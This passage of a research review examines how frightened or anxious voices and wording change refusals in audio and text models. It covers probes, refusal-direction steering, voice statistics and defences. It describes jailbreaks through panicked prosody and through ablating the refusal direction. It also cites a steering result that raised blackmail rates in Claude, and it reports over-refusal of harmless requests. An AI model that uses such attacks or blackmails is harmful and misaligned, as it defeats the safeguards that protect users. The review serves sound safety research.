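Recent models still miss subtler cues. In *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, Li, Dong and Vesal (2026) tested whether seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, could tell from a recording if the speaker was in pain. The speakers read neutral sentences during an experiment in which they held a hand in very cold or warm water. The models' accuracy, averaged over the pain and no-pain recordings, was between 48% and 50%, no better than chance. When the same people stated their pain rating aloud, accuracy rose to between 89% and almost 100%.

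The recordings did contain information about pain. Li, Dong and Vesal trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on Qwen2.5-Omni. It identified pain with 74.1% accuracy from an early stage of audio processing, but was less accurate in later layers. Giving models the acoustic measurements as text made them up to 32 points better at picking the recording with more pain.

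Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, found a similar decline in Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. Their probes identified a speaker's age, gender and emotion well from the first seven of 28 layers, but accuracy dropped at the next layer and kept falling until it was near chance. The models' representation of what the speaker wanted became much clearer at the layer where accuracy first dropped. Yang and colleagues suggest that training focused on the content of speech suppresses information about the voice.

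These results make it less likely that models react to a frightened voice the way people do, who recognise the fear and want to help. A voice may still affect refusals even when the model cannot name the emotion.

### Why recognition belongs beside refusal

Measuring whether a model recognises an emotion helps to explain a change in refusals, or the lack of one.

| | Refusals change | Refusals do not change |
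|---|---|---|
| **Model names the emotion** | Emotion is a plausible cause | The model may hear the emotion but not use it |
| **Model cannot name the emotion** | An artifact is more likely | The recording may not have conveyed emotion to the model |

A finding that fear has no effect means little if the model cannot distinguish fearful speech from neutral speech. The same recordings might affect a model that distinguishes them better. According to Koduru and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni identified the speaking style in 53.7% of recordings, far more often than Qwen2-Audio, so a null result for fear would have to be interpreted differently for each model.

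Testing whether a model recognizes emotion in a voice requires a neutral recording for comparison. Qwen3.5 Omni Flash labeled the frightened speaker as frightened in all 20 runs, but it did the same for the calm speaker. If only the frightened recording had been tested, the model would have had a perfect score.

A wrong answer is also hard to interpret. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) tests whether models can identify a vocal cue before studying how they process it. Baichuan-Omni 1.5 scored 9.9% on emotion, below chance (12.5%), so the researchers excluded it from that part of the study. They note that the test cannot distinguish a model that fails to perceive emotion from one that perceives it but does not answer in the required form. Testing with both multiple-choice and free-text answers would help distinguish these cases.

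Experimenters should ask the model about emotion in a separate conversation, because drawing its attention to the voice can change the decision being measured. In the test of real-time systems, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live approved a bank transfer from a frightened caller in all five runs. When it was instructed to notice the caller's delivery and not to act on the words alone if the caller sounded distressed, it passed the transfer to staff in all five runs.

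The most useful analysis compares individual recordings. Suppose a model recognises fear in half of the frightened recordings. If harmful answers are more common in that half, after controlling for pitch, speed and loudness, this supports the emotion explanation. If they are equally common in both halves, whether the model labels a recording as fearful probably has little effect on whether it refuses.

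### A worked example of paired voices

*Safety for Whom?* shows how to compare voices without overstating small differences. The study varied the speaker's apparent age and sex, but the same method would apply to emotion. Qwen2.5-Omni received 290 harmful requests with first-person video, each spoken in five synthetic voices: a girl, a boy, two women and a man. Only the voice differed between versions of a request.

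The unsafe rate ranged from 68.3% with one woman's voice to 72.1% with the man's and the other woman's. Every voice read the same requests, so the researchers could use McNemar's test on each of the ten pairs of voices.

The man's voice led to 11 more unsafe answers than the first woman's, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.035. That value implies that 17 requests got unsafe answers only with the man's voice and six only with the first woman's. The second woman's voice also led to 11 more unsafe answers than the first woman's, but the safety of the answer changed for more requests (19 in one direction and eight in the other), so the p-value was higher, at 0.052.

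Neither difference was significant after Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest of the ten p-values by ten, the next smallest by nine, and so on. The adjusted p-values were 0.35 and 0.47. A researcher who tested all ten pairs but reported only the first difference could have claimed that male voices make the model less safe.

Voice may still have a moderate effect. The difference between the boy's and the man's voices was −2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.6 to 1.0. The boy's voice also came from a different company's synthesiser, so any difference could reflect age, the synthesiser or both. With only two male voices, the study cannot separate the effect of a speaker's sex from that of a particular voice.

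It would also help to play the same recordings to the model a second time and count the answers that change. The researchers could then estimate how many of the 23 changes between the man and the woman to expect from randomness alone.

### How many requests are enough?

The number of requests depends mainly on the size of the difference. For two separate groups, a standard approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

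where n is the number of requests per condition and p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

To detect a rise from 2% to 4%, the calculation is

7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

A rise from 4% to 40% needs only

7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.24) / 0.1296 ≈ 17

The approximation is rough for such small samples, and an exact test would need about 22. Even so, Qian and Li's 95 requests were more than enough to detect an effect as large as the one they found with panic. The 520 AdvBench instructions are too few to reliably detect a rise from 2% to 4% if the groups are separate.

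Using the same requests in both conditions can reduce the number needed to detect a rise in success rate from 2% to 4%. In the best case, every request that succeeds in the neutral voice also succeeds in the emotional one, and about 390 requests are enough. If success in one voice is independent of success in the other, pairing gives no advantage and the number stays near 1,140. Testing more emotions increases the number needed. For separate groups, it rises to about 1,930 with a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons.

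These numbers assume independent requests and don't determine how many voices to use. A conclusion about panic in general also needs many actors, each reading in both a neutral and a panicked voice.

### Equivalent controls for text

Text experiments don't have to control for clipping or pitch, and the experimenter can see every word the model receives. But emotional text usually differs from neutral text in length, subject and wording, and each difference needs its own control.

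A length-matched control adds neutral text with the same number of tokens as the emotional text, in the same position. Huo and colleagues used the spoken equivalent to test whether length explained why rating models preferred more detailed sentences to shorter ones with the same meaning (average preference 0.71). When they lengthened the short recordings with silence or repeated speech, the models did not prefer the longer copies to the originals (0.41 and 0.46). The detailed version still had a preference of 0.70 against a padded recording of the same length, so length alone did not explain the result.

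FreakOut-LLM lacks a topic-matched control, which would describe the same events without the emotion. The calm version of a car crash story would keep the injuries, the order of events and the first-person narrator, but remove expressions of terror. Readers who do not know the purpose should rate both versions for emotion and danger, because removing the terror may also make the crash seem less serious.

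One paraphrase control uses several versions of each emotional passage, preferably by different writers, to test whether the effect depends on particular wording. Another uses several neutral rewordings of the request to measure the effect of rewording alone, which the persuasion experiments' neutral prompts showed can be large.

If adding emotion requires rewording the harmful request, independent readers should write down who would carry out the act, what help the user wants and why. If they describe a version that is fearful in tone as a request for protection, the user is no longer asking for the same thing as in the plain version, and the experimenter should remove it before testing any model.

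## What happens inside the model?

Researchers have looked for a link between emotion and refusal inside a few open models, with mixed results. In two text models, a sentence about the user's anxiety moved harmless requests towards refusal. In Qwen2-Audio, a panicked voice moved the model's internal state away from refusal. Neither result shows that an internal representation of emotion caused the change.

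### Activations, probes and the refusal direction

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict something, such as whether the model is about to refuse. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

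Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, went further by changing the activations. They ran 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result, scaled to length 1, is the refusal direction, r. The projection of an activation x onto r measures how far x lies along that direction:

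projection = x · r = x₁r₁ + x₂r₂ + … + xₙrₙ

Suppose activations have only two dimensions and average (4, 6) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r is (0.6, 0.8). A calm request with activation (2, 3) has a projection of 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6. If adding an emotional sentence changes the activation to (3, 3), the projection rises to 4.2, a shift of 0.6 towards refusal. That is still closer to the harmless average's projection of 2.2 than to the harmful average's 7.2.

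Steering means changing activations while the model runs. A researcher can add a multiple of r, or remove the projection entirely:

x′ = x − (x · r) r

For the calm request, this gives (2, 3) − 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.16, 0.12), whose projection onto (0.6, 0.8) is zero. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful instructions. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

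Later research has complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and finds that the directions differ. Steering along any of them, however, produces a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that separates a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal. A jailbroken model can therefore answer a request while still representing it as harmful.

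### Anxious wording and harmless requests

In *EmoRSS*, Miao and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 256 harmless and 256 harmful requests. Before each request they put a first-person sentence in which the user was either anxious or distressed or, in the matching version, calm. They used 48 pairs of these sentences, with wording that ranged from openly naming the anxiety to describing a knotted stomach. A human rater and GPT-4o checked 64 complete prompt pairs and found none in which the added sentence changed what the user was asking for.

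The researchers used half of the requests to find a refusal direction and the other half to test it. They trained a probe at every layer to tell refusals from answers, using only the calm versions of the requests. The probes were most accurate at layer 22 in Llama and layer 25 in Qwen3, and the researchers took the direction from the weights of those two probes.

| | Llama, calm | Llama, emotional | Qwen3, calm | Qwen3, emotional |
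|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 17.19% | 21.35% | 6.25% | 22.91% |
| Harmful requests answered | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.56% | 0.52% |

For harmless requests, distress also increased the projection onto the refusal direction and made the answer more likely to start with a word that opens a refusal. Harmful requests showed no consistent shift.

Every version included an added sentence, so the comparison is between distress and stated calm. Telling the model that the user is calm might also change how often it refuses. The results may not apply to anger or pleading, because every emotional sentence expressed distress.

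Llama's refusals of harmless requests increased only slightly when the requests were emotional. The emotional rates give equal weight to three benchmarks that supplied different numbers of requests. If each request is weighted equally instead, Llama refused 25 of the 128 emotional versions, or 19.53%. If the 17.19% for calm requests is a share of all 128, Llama refused 22 of them, so distress added only three refusals. Qwen3's refusals increased much more, from about eight to 27.

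However, Miao and colleagues also sorted the answers by type, and for Qwen3 they counted only 18 unanswered emotional requests, including those that received sympathy but no help. That is hard to reconcile with 27 refusals. Either the two counts use different definitions of refusal or one of them is wrong.

### Reversing the shift

The correction method in *EmoRSS* uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many separate features. Miao and colleagues picked the 32 features most closely aligned with the refusal direction and called the space they span the refusal subspace. They measured the average change that distress caused in those features, then subtracted it from the activation just before the model began its answer.

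A random-direction control pushes the activation by the same amount in an arbitrary direction. If the control works equally well, the benefit comes from disturbing the model and has nothing to do with emotion or refusal. The table shows how often the models refused harmless emotional requests.

| Change to the activation | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.35% | 22.91% |
| Subtract the emotional shift in the refusal subspace | 18.75% | 17.97% |
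| Push against the single refusal direction | 21.35% | 18.75% |
| Push in a random direction | 19.53% | 21.09% |

If these rates are shares of all 128 requests, the random push left 25 refusals in Llama and 27 in Qwen3, the same as with no push, so it may have changed nothing. On that count, the correction led to one fewer refusal in Llama and four fewer in Qwen3 than either the random push or no push, reductions of 0.8 and 3.1 percentage points. The reported reductions are 2.60 and 4.94 points, so the table appears to mix two ways of averaging.

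An earlier test of the refusal direction itself, apparently on calm requests, has similar problems. In Llama, pushing against the refusal direction lowered refusals from 17.19% to 6.25%, but pushing in a random direction also lowered them, to 11.46%. In Qwen3, the refusal direction had the same effect as a random one. Pushing along either raised refusals from 6.25% to 8.85%, and pushing against either also raised them, to 8.33%. Only the refusal subspace worked as expected both ways, with refusals rising to 11.72% when pushed along it and falling to 3.12% when pushed against it.

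A single random control can also be misleading. In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) steered audio models through their attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Five equally sized random sets of heads produced accuracies that differed by 64 percentage points in one model and by 2.5 in another. Although this was a different kind of intervention, the spread is a good reason to test many random directions and report how much the results vary.

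For their main results, Miao and colleagues multiplied the correction by 20 in Llama and by 10 in Qwen3. Refusals of harmless emotional requests fell to 7.29% in both models. Llama's rate was well below its 17.19% for calm requests, so the larger correction must have done more than cancel the effect of distress. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this and call the larger settings amplified steering. Harmful answers stayed at zero in Llama. In Qwen3, they rose from 0.52% to 2.08%, and the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 65.0% to 61.5%.

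### Emotion directions

Other researchers start from emotion and test whether it affects behaviour. *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, identified 171 emotion directions in Claude, according to a summary in Jeong's *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026). Jeong reports that steering towards "desperate" raised the rate of blackmail in a test from 22% to 72%, and steering towards "calm" cut it to zero.

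These results make it plausible that an emotion direction could affect refusals, but blackmail is a different behaviour from answering a harmful request. Steering may also push activations further than any user's message would. The method may not carry over to smaller models. Jeong changed the emotional tone of text from open models of up to 3 billion parameters, but the directions for opposite emotions, such as happy and sad, did not point in opposite directions in any of the models studied.

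Sun, Yan and colleagues tested refusal directly in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026). Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activated or calm they are). Fear and sadness are both unpleasant, but fear is higher in arousal. The researchers used labelled texts to compute a direction for each of 27 emotions, then found two axes that matched the emotions' valence and arousal.

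Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards higher arousal lowered its refusal rate on HarmBench requests from 86.5% to 59.5% at a fairly strong setting and to about 5% at the strongest. At the strongest setting, between 29% and 71% of arousal-steered outputs no longer resembled the model's normal text, so some of the drop may reflect broken answers. The evidence from Qwen3 14B is cleaner, because its refusal rate fell from 89.5% to 67.0% while fewer than 1% of its outputs broke down. Steering Llama in random directions changed its refusal rate by no more than three percentage points.

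Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal acts on the words that open a refusal. About 83% of Llama's refusals began with "I", usually as part of "I can't". When the researchers froze the scores of 21 words typical of refusing or complying, so that the model could not update them as it wrote, refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%. Freezing 21 random words had no effect. If they are right, arousal could make a refusal less likely without changing how the model represents the request.

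The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues is nearly perpendicular to the plane of the two emotion axes. The angle is 86.5 degrees, so only about 6% of the direction's length lies in the plane. Steering by arousal and removing the refusal direction therefore seem to be largely separate ways of changing the same behaviour.

The directions for individual emotions had different effects from the arousal axis. Adding the direction for anger, disgust, excitement, fear, joy or sadness raised Llama's refusal rate, to between 90.5% and 93.5% at the weakest setting reported. Sun and colleagues attribute such effects to each emotion's mix of valence and arousal. But Llama rated joy and excitement as very pleasant and high in arousal, so by that explanation both should have made refusal less likely.

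The way the axes were built may explain the conflict. Before fitting them, the researchers subtracted the average of all emotion directions. The axes therefore describe how emotions differ from one another, and may leave out whatever separates emotional text from neutral text. If that shared component makes refusal more likely, adding any emotion could increase refusals even though moving from a calm emotion to an excited one reduces them. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would fit the results for anxious wording in *EmoRSS*.

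### Panicked speech in Qwen2-Audio

Qian and Li also examined Qwen2-Audio's activations. They report projections onto a refusal direction for four of the six deliveries in their experiment.

| Delivery | Projection onto the refusal direction | Harmful answers (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | +0.42 | 4 |
| Fast | −0.18 | 32 |
| Commanding (different speaker) | −0.24 | 29 |
| Panicked | −0.31 | 38 |

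The neutral voice has by far the highest projection and the fewest harmful answers. The projection for fast speech is more than four-fifths of the way from neutral to panic, although fast speech need not express emotion. The projections and the harmful answers also come from different sets of recordings, so they can't show whether the recordings with the lowest projections were the ones that produced harmful answers.

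The change from positive to negative has no meaning by itself. In the worked example above, harmful and harmless instructions both had positive projections, and the boundary between them was well above zero. To interpret −0.31, we would need to know the typical projections of requests that Qwen2-Audio refuses and of those it answers, which the paper does not report.

Qian and Li call the analysis exploratory and leave it out of their main claims. It covers one model and 200 examples, and they say that unfamiliar speech, changes in attention or a response resembling empathy could each explain the shift. They also altered the activations of one attention head, head 11 in layer 14. They report that restoring "benign" activations made harmful answers less frequent and that random changes made little difference, but give no counts for either.

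Qian and Li say they chose this head from a grid of 28 layers with 28 heads each, or 784 heads. That does not match the published descriptions of Qwen2-Audio. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) states that the model's language component is Qwen-7B, which *Qwen-Audio* (2023) describes as having 32 layers. Das reports that the version Qian and Li tested has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads.

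The mismatch may be a typing error, or the search may have missed 240 heads. The analysis may also have used another model, such as Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, which has 28 layers. The mismatch casts doubt on the claim that head 11 in layer 14 ranked highest in Qwen2-Audio, but it does not rule out the finding, because that head exists in a grid of either size.

### From a shift to a cause

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, show why a shift in activations is weak evidence of a cause. They played harmful and harmless requests in a synthetic voice to five audio models. For each request, they calculated a refusal margin, which compares the model's scores for words that begin a refusal with its scores for words that begin an answer.

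At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, the activations separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but removing the direction there lowered the margin by only 0.10. Removing it at layer 16 lowered the margin by 7.10. Part of this drop probably comes from differences in phrasing, because the harmless requests came from templates. With more natural harmless requests, the drop at layer 16 was 1.79, still far more than at layer 8.

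A lower margin did not always lead to a harmful answer either. Steering reduced the margin by similar amounts in four models, but turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA2.5-Audio.

One of Foo and Lee's methods could be applied to emotional speech, though they did not vary emotion. After removing the refusal direction, they restored each request's original projection onto it and recovered 95% of the lost margin. A researcher could give panicked recordings the projections of their neutral versions. If the model then refused as often as it does for the neutral recordings, the shift along the refusal direction would be a likely cause of the harmful answers. If it still answered, the shift would probably be a side effect.

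### Four explanations compared

Several mechanisms could produce these results, and more than one may operate at once. The table covers harmful requests.

| Explanation | What should happen to the answers | What should happen inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| The input is unlike the examples in refusal training | Any unusual delivery or wording weakens refusals, emotional or not | The refusal projection falls, but the model still represents the request as harmful |
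| Refusing competes with helping someone in distress | Fear and grief weaken refusals more than speed or contempt does | The model represents the user as distressed, and removing that representation restores refusals |
| An internal emotion representation affects refusal | Text and speech that produce the same representation have similar effects | Removing the emotion direction restores refusals, and removing random directions does not |
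| The model mishears the words | Answers become vague or off-topic, and the transcripts contain errors | The model represents the request as less harmful |

The first two explanations correspond to what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalisation and competing objectives. For Qwen2-Audio, unfamiliar input still fits best, because fast and commanding speech also shifted the activations in much the same way as panic did. Mishearing fits poorly, because Qian and Li counted an answer as harmful only if it had substantial harmful content, which a model is unlikely to produce if it has misunderstood the request. Mishearing remains a good explanation for SALMONN 7B's answers to angry speech.

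With anxious text, the competition may instead be between helping with the user's feelings and helping with the task. In two examples in *EmoRSS*, the models refused a harmless writing task and suggested that the user seek mental health support. Trying to help a distressed user can therefore make a model either more or less likely to refuse, and the competing-objectives explanation does not predict which.

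An internal emotion representation is the hardest explanation to assess. Steering experiments show that manipulating such a representation can change refusals, but not that an ordinary emotional message activates it strongly enough to have that effect. The anxiety questionnaires in FreakOut-LLM do not settle this either.

### Why text and voice results differ

The difference between the results for anxious text and panicked speech partly reflects differences between the experiments. The clearest shift towards refusal came from harmless requests in text models, while the shift away from refusal came with harmful answers in one audio model. Nobody has measured both kinds of emotion on the same requests in the same model.

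Text results also conflict. *FreakOut-LLM*'s stressful stories slightly increased harmful answers in the two models that Miao and colleagues tested. Those stories were long accounts of danger in the system prompt, whereas the anxious sentences were short and came directly before the user's request. *EmoRSS* could also have missed an effect that small, because a two-percentage-point increase would add only two or three answers to its harmful test requests.

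Emotional wording may matter because a user who writes about overwhelming anxiety resembles the people in crisis whom developers train models to treat carefully. An AdvBench instruction read in a panicked voice contains no such wording, and Qwen2-Audio is poor at naming a speaker's tone, so the model might react to the unusual sound without treating the speaker as a person in distress.

Arousal is another possible explanation. Sun and colleagues put 15 short negative sentences, such as news of a friend's death, before requests. All moved Llama's activations towards unpleasantness and lower arousal, and the sentence with the largest shift raised refusals by 30%. If panicked speech moved an audio model towards higher arousal instead, their account would predict fewer refusals. But whispering also weakened Qwen2-Audio's refusals, and a whisper would not normally suggest high arousal. No one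 has yet measured where either kind of speech falls on these axes.

Qwen2.5-Omni would be a good model for a direct comparison. Foo and Lee found that a refusal direction computed from typed requests had 99% as much effect on its spoken input as one computed from speech, so projection onto that one direction could be used to measure both typed and spoken requests. An experimenter could present each request as plain text, as text with an anxious sentence, in a neutral voice with the same sentence, and in a panicked voice without it. If the anxious sentence raised the projection whether typed or spoken, and the panicked voice lowered it, the difference would depend on whether the emotion was in the words or the delivery. If the sentence raised the projection only when typed, the change from text to speech would matter more.

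## Which defences work, and do they cause needless refusals?

Filters and cautious instructions can sharply reduce harmful answers to emotional or unusual speech, but they also make models refuse harmless requests. In the two main tests, models with a defence refused between 2% and 46% of harmless requests. The tests used different models and requests, so this range can't be used to rank the defences.

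Besides causing needless refusals, a defence could make a model ignore useful information in the speaker's voice. A frightened caller may need a different answer from a calm one, and a child's voice should sometimes change what a model tells the speaker.

### When only the voice shows the risk

In VoxSafeBench's emotion task, an angry speaker asks a harmless question about using a dangerous tool, and the model should calm the speaker first. In other tasks, a child asks how to use a power drill, and someone with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away.

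Wang and colleagues gave every model a general reminder that the voice might matter. They counted an answer as aware of the risk only if it named the cue and then either added a warning or declined, so a blanket refusal earned no credit. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro, the model with the highest overall score.

| Cue | Identifies the cue when asked | Responds to the cue in the voice | Responds to the cue in writing |
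|---|---|---|---|
| Slurred speech | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| Child's voice | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Anger | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% |

GPT-4o Audio never responded to the anger or the child's voice. Synthetic speech does not seem to explain the low scores for anger, because the average across models rose only from 5.5% to 8.5% when three people recorded the same scripts.

Gemini 3 Pro usually failed to respond to anger even when the prompt described it in words. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have not learned that they should calm the speaker first. But the expected answer is also debatable, because someone who angrily asks how to use a sharpened knife may just be frustrated while cooking dinner. VoxSafeBench gives equal credit for a word of caution and a refusal, although the caution would barely inconvenience that person and the refusal would be needless.

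### Training a model to use the voice

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *ParaBridge*, trained the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni to respond to such cues without a reminder. The method uses the model as its own teacher:

1. The model answers a spoken request without the reminder.
2. The same model receives the request with the reminder, and the researchers record the probability it gives to every possible next token at each point in that answer.
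3. Training moves the probabilities without the reminder towards those with it.

The training measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities, p and q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Here m is the average of p and q, and KL(p‖m) is the sum of p × ln(p/m) over all tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that starts an ordinary answer and one that starts a warning. Without the reminder their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and with it they are 0.3 and 0.7. The averages are 0.6 and 0.4, and the divergence is about 0.21. It would be zero if the reminder did not change the probabilities.

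Across six VoxSafeBench tasks, the model responded to the cue 14.6% of the time before training and 40.3% afterwards. The reminder without training raised the rate to 29.0%. Scores on three general tests of audio and text ability changed by less than half a point.

On the emotion task, the rate rose from 0% to 55.56%, although the 1,000 training examples involved only children's voices and children in the background. That figure needs caution because the same model, with a reminder but no training, scored 29.41% on the emotion task in *ParaBridge* and only 1.3% in VoxSafeBench. The VoxSafeBench task has 160 items, and no whole number out of 160 gives 29.41% or 55.56%, so *ParaBridge* may leave some answers out of the count or use a different set of items.

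When Wang and colleagues removed the risky cue from the same requests, for example by using an adult's voice instead of a child's, the trained model wrongly reacted to 3.4% of them, compared with 6.1% for the original model with a reminder. With neutral voices in place of emotional ones, the rates were 7.3% and 10.4%, so training had not simply made the model more suspicious. But the benefit of training faded in longer conversations, and by the third turn the trained model responded to only 7.9% of the child-related cues.

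The main *ParaBridge* results do not include harmful requests in emotional voices, so they do not show whether a model that pays more attention to fear also becomes easier to jailbreak with a frightened voice.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

*AOR-Bench* measures over-refusal in audio models. It pairs speech that sounds harmful with background sounds that make it harmless, such as the sounds of a video game, a sports match or an emergency response. The 500 main recordings combine 50 backgrounds with ten spoken requests each. People who checked a sample judged 95.3% of the complete recordings harmless and 92.0% of the spoken parts harmful on their own.

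All 12 models refused some of the harmless recordings, from 17.8% for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Adding a written description of the background lowered every model's refusal rate, so many of these refusals probably happened because the models failed to use the background sounds.

Emotion had a small effect on refusals, and its direction differed between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 68.5% of the requests in a happy voice, 67.3% in a fearful one and 65.8% in a neutral one. For Qwen3-Omni, the rates were 44.5%, 45.5% and 49.8%, so it refused slightly less when the voice was emotional. The paper's description of the recordings lists an angry voice instead of a fearful one, so the voice reported as fearful may have been angry.

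Changing the speaker affected Qwen3-Omni more than changing the emotion did. It refused 49.8% of requests in male voices and 41.8% in female ones. The researchers see no consistent pattern across models and suggest that current models may not detect such cues well enough. That would fit the low emotion-recognition scores in LISTEN.

A low over-refusal rate is only useful if the model still refuses harmful requests, so *AOR-Bench* combines the two:

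balance score = 2 × T × (1 − O) / (T + 1 − O)

T is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and O is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The score is high only if the model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. Qwen2-Audio had the highest average, 82.8%, although a model could also score well if the background sounds stopped it from recognising the harmful words.

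The researchers tried two remedies. Telling models to reason about the background and the request together lowered GPT-Audio's over-refusal from 43% to 18%, but they report no matching figure for harmful requests. Subtracting a refusal direction from the model's activations also reduced over-refusal, but it made three open models refuse fewer harmful requests. Any general change in willingness to refuse is likely to bring this trade-off.

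### Rewriting emotional text in neutral language

For text, Panda and Rai suggest removing the emotion from a request before the model receives it. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite each styled prompt in neutral language and sent the rewrites to the 16 models from their attack experiment. The table shows attack success rates averaged over those models.

| Request set | Original | After restyling | After neutral rewriting |
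|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 36.1% | 11.0% |
| MultiJail | 4.9% | 28.8% | 7.6% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 48.7% | 5.7% |

Neutral rewriting lowered the attack success rate on all three sets. On HarmBench and MultiJail, it brought the average back to roughly the level of the original requests. On JailbreakHub, the neutral versions succeeded far less often than the originals for every model. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave harmful answers to 49.4% of the originals and 7.0% of the neutral versions.

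Panda and Rai treat these drops as evidence that style caused much of the jailbreaks' success. But a rewrite that only removed the added style should have returned the JailbreakHub rate to about 32%, not 6%. GPT-4.1 probably removed role-play, false claims and other persuasive devices from the original jailbreak prompts along with the emotion. It may also have softened or dropped some of the harmful requests. People could check this by comparing the requests in the original and neutral versions.

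Panda and Rai do not specify whether they tested one neutral version of each request or one for each of the 11 styles. If they tested 11, the results would provide much of the neutral control that their headline comparison lacks, and would suggest that style had an effect beyond that of extra attempts. If they tested only one, the smaller number of attempts could explain much of the drop.

They also do not report how neutral rewriting affects harmless emotional messages. Rewriting might reduce needless refusals, since anxious wording made two models in *EmoRSS* refuse more harmless requests. But it would hide the user's distress from the model, and someone who writes in despair may need a reply that takes that distress into account. One solution would be to use the neutral version only to decide whether to refuse, and the original message to write the answer.

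### Separating the goal from its framing

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, leave the prompt as it is and look for suspicious framing in the model's activations. They treat every prompt as a goal (what the user wants) plus a framing (how the user presents it). In their account, the model complies if

w · (r − b) > U

where r stands for the rewards of doing the task, b for the penalties, w for the weight that the framing puts on each consideration, and U for a threshold. A frightened plea could thus increase the weight on helping without changing the task.

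To separate a prompt's goal from its framing, the researchers had GPT-4.1 create thousands of prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, or the reverse. They then trained a small network to turn a model's activations into two lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. The detector, FrameShield, compares a new prompt's framing with those of about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags the prompt if its framing is too unusual. The researchers set the threshold so that, in theory, it would flag about 5% of harmless prompts.

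The better version of FrameShield classified 74% to 94% of prompts correctly, depending on which of eight text models supplied the activations. An existing detector, JBShield, was correct on 59% to 75%. Farzam and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of jailbreaks caught with the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks, but they do not list false alarms separately.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a defence flags harmless prompts. If half of the test prompts were harmful, the published figures imply that the better version would have caught just over half of the jailbreaks with Llama 3 8B and flagged almost no harmless prompts. With Llama 2 7B, a simpler version would have caught nearly all the jailbreaks but flagged about four-fifths of the harmless prompts.

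The main experiments do not test emotional framing. FrameShield looks for unusual framings, so it might flag a grieving user because few of its harmless examples express grief. A sensible first step would be to add many harmless messages from distressed people to those examples, then count separately how many such messages it flags.

### Filters for emotional speech

The most direct test of defences against emotional speech is a small pilot in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*. Qian and Li tested five defences on Qwen2-Audio using their six spoken deliveries. To measure false refusals, they used 500 harmless recordings of emotional speech.

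| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate | False refusals | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.3% | Not reported | |
| TDNF | Adds noise to the recording | 14.7% | 8.4% | 50 ms |
| Immune | Steers the answer as the model writes it | 12.6% | 4.6% | 350 ms |
| SmoothGuard | Combines answers to several noisy copies | 9.5% | 4.0% | 420 ms |
| Pro-Guard-Lite | Checks words, delivery and response | 6.3% | 2.8% | 180 ms |
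| Pro-Guard-Full | Also uses the model's token scores | 3.2% | 2.0% | 280 ms |

Pro-Guard is Qian and Li's own filter. The full version needs the model's scores for possible first words, which companies often do not provide. The attack success rates match whole numbers out of 95 requests, so Pro-Guard-Full probably let through three and Pro-Guard-Lite six. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two versions, but the drop from 44 without a defence is too large for that.

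Removing the check on words weakened Pro-Guard more than removing the check on delivery did. This makes sense because the attack leaves the harmful words unchanged, so a filter can still recognise the request as dangerous even if the panicked voice has weakened the model's refusal.

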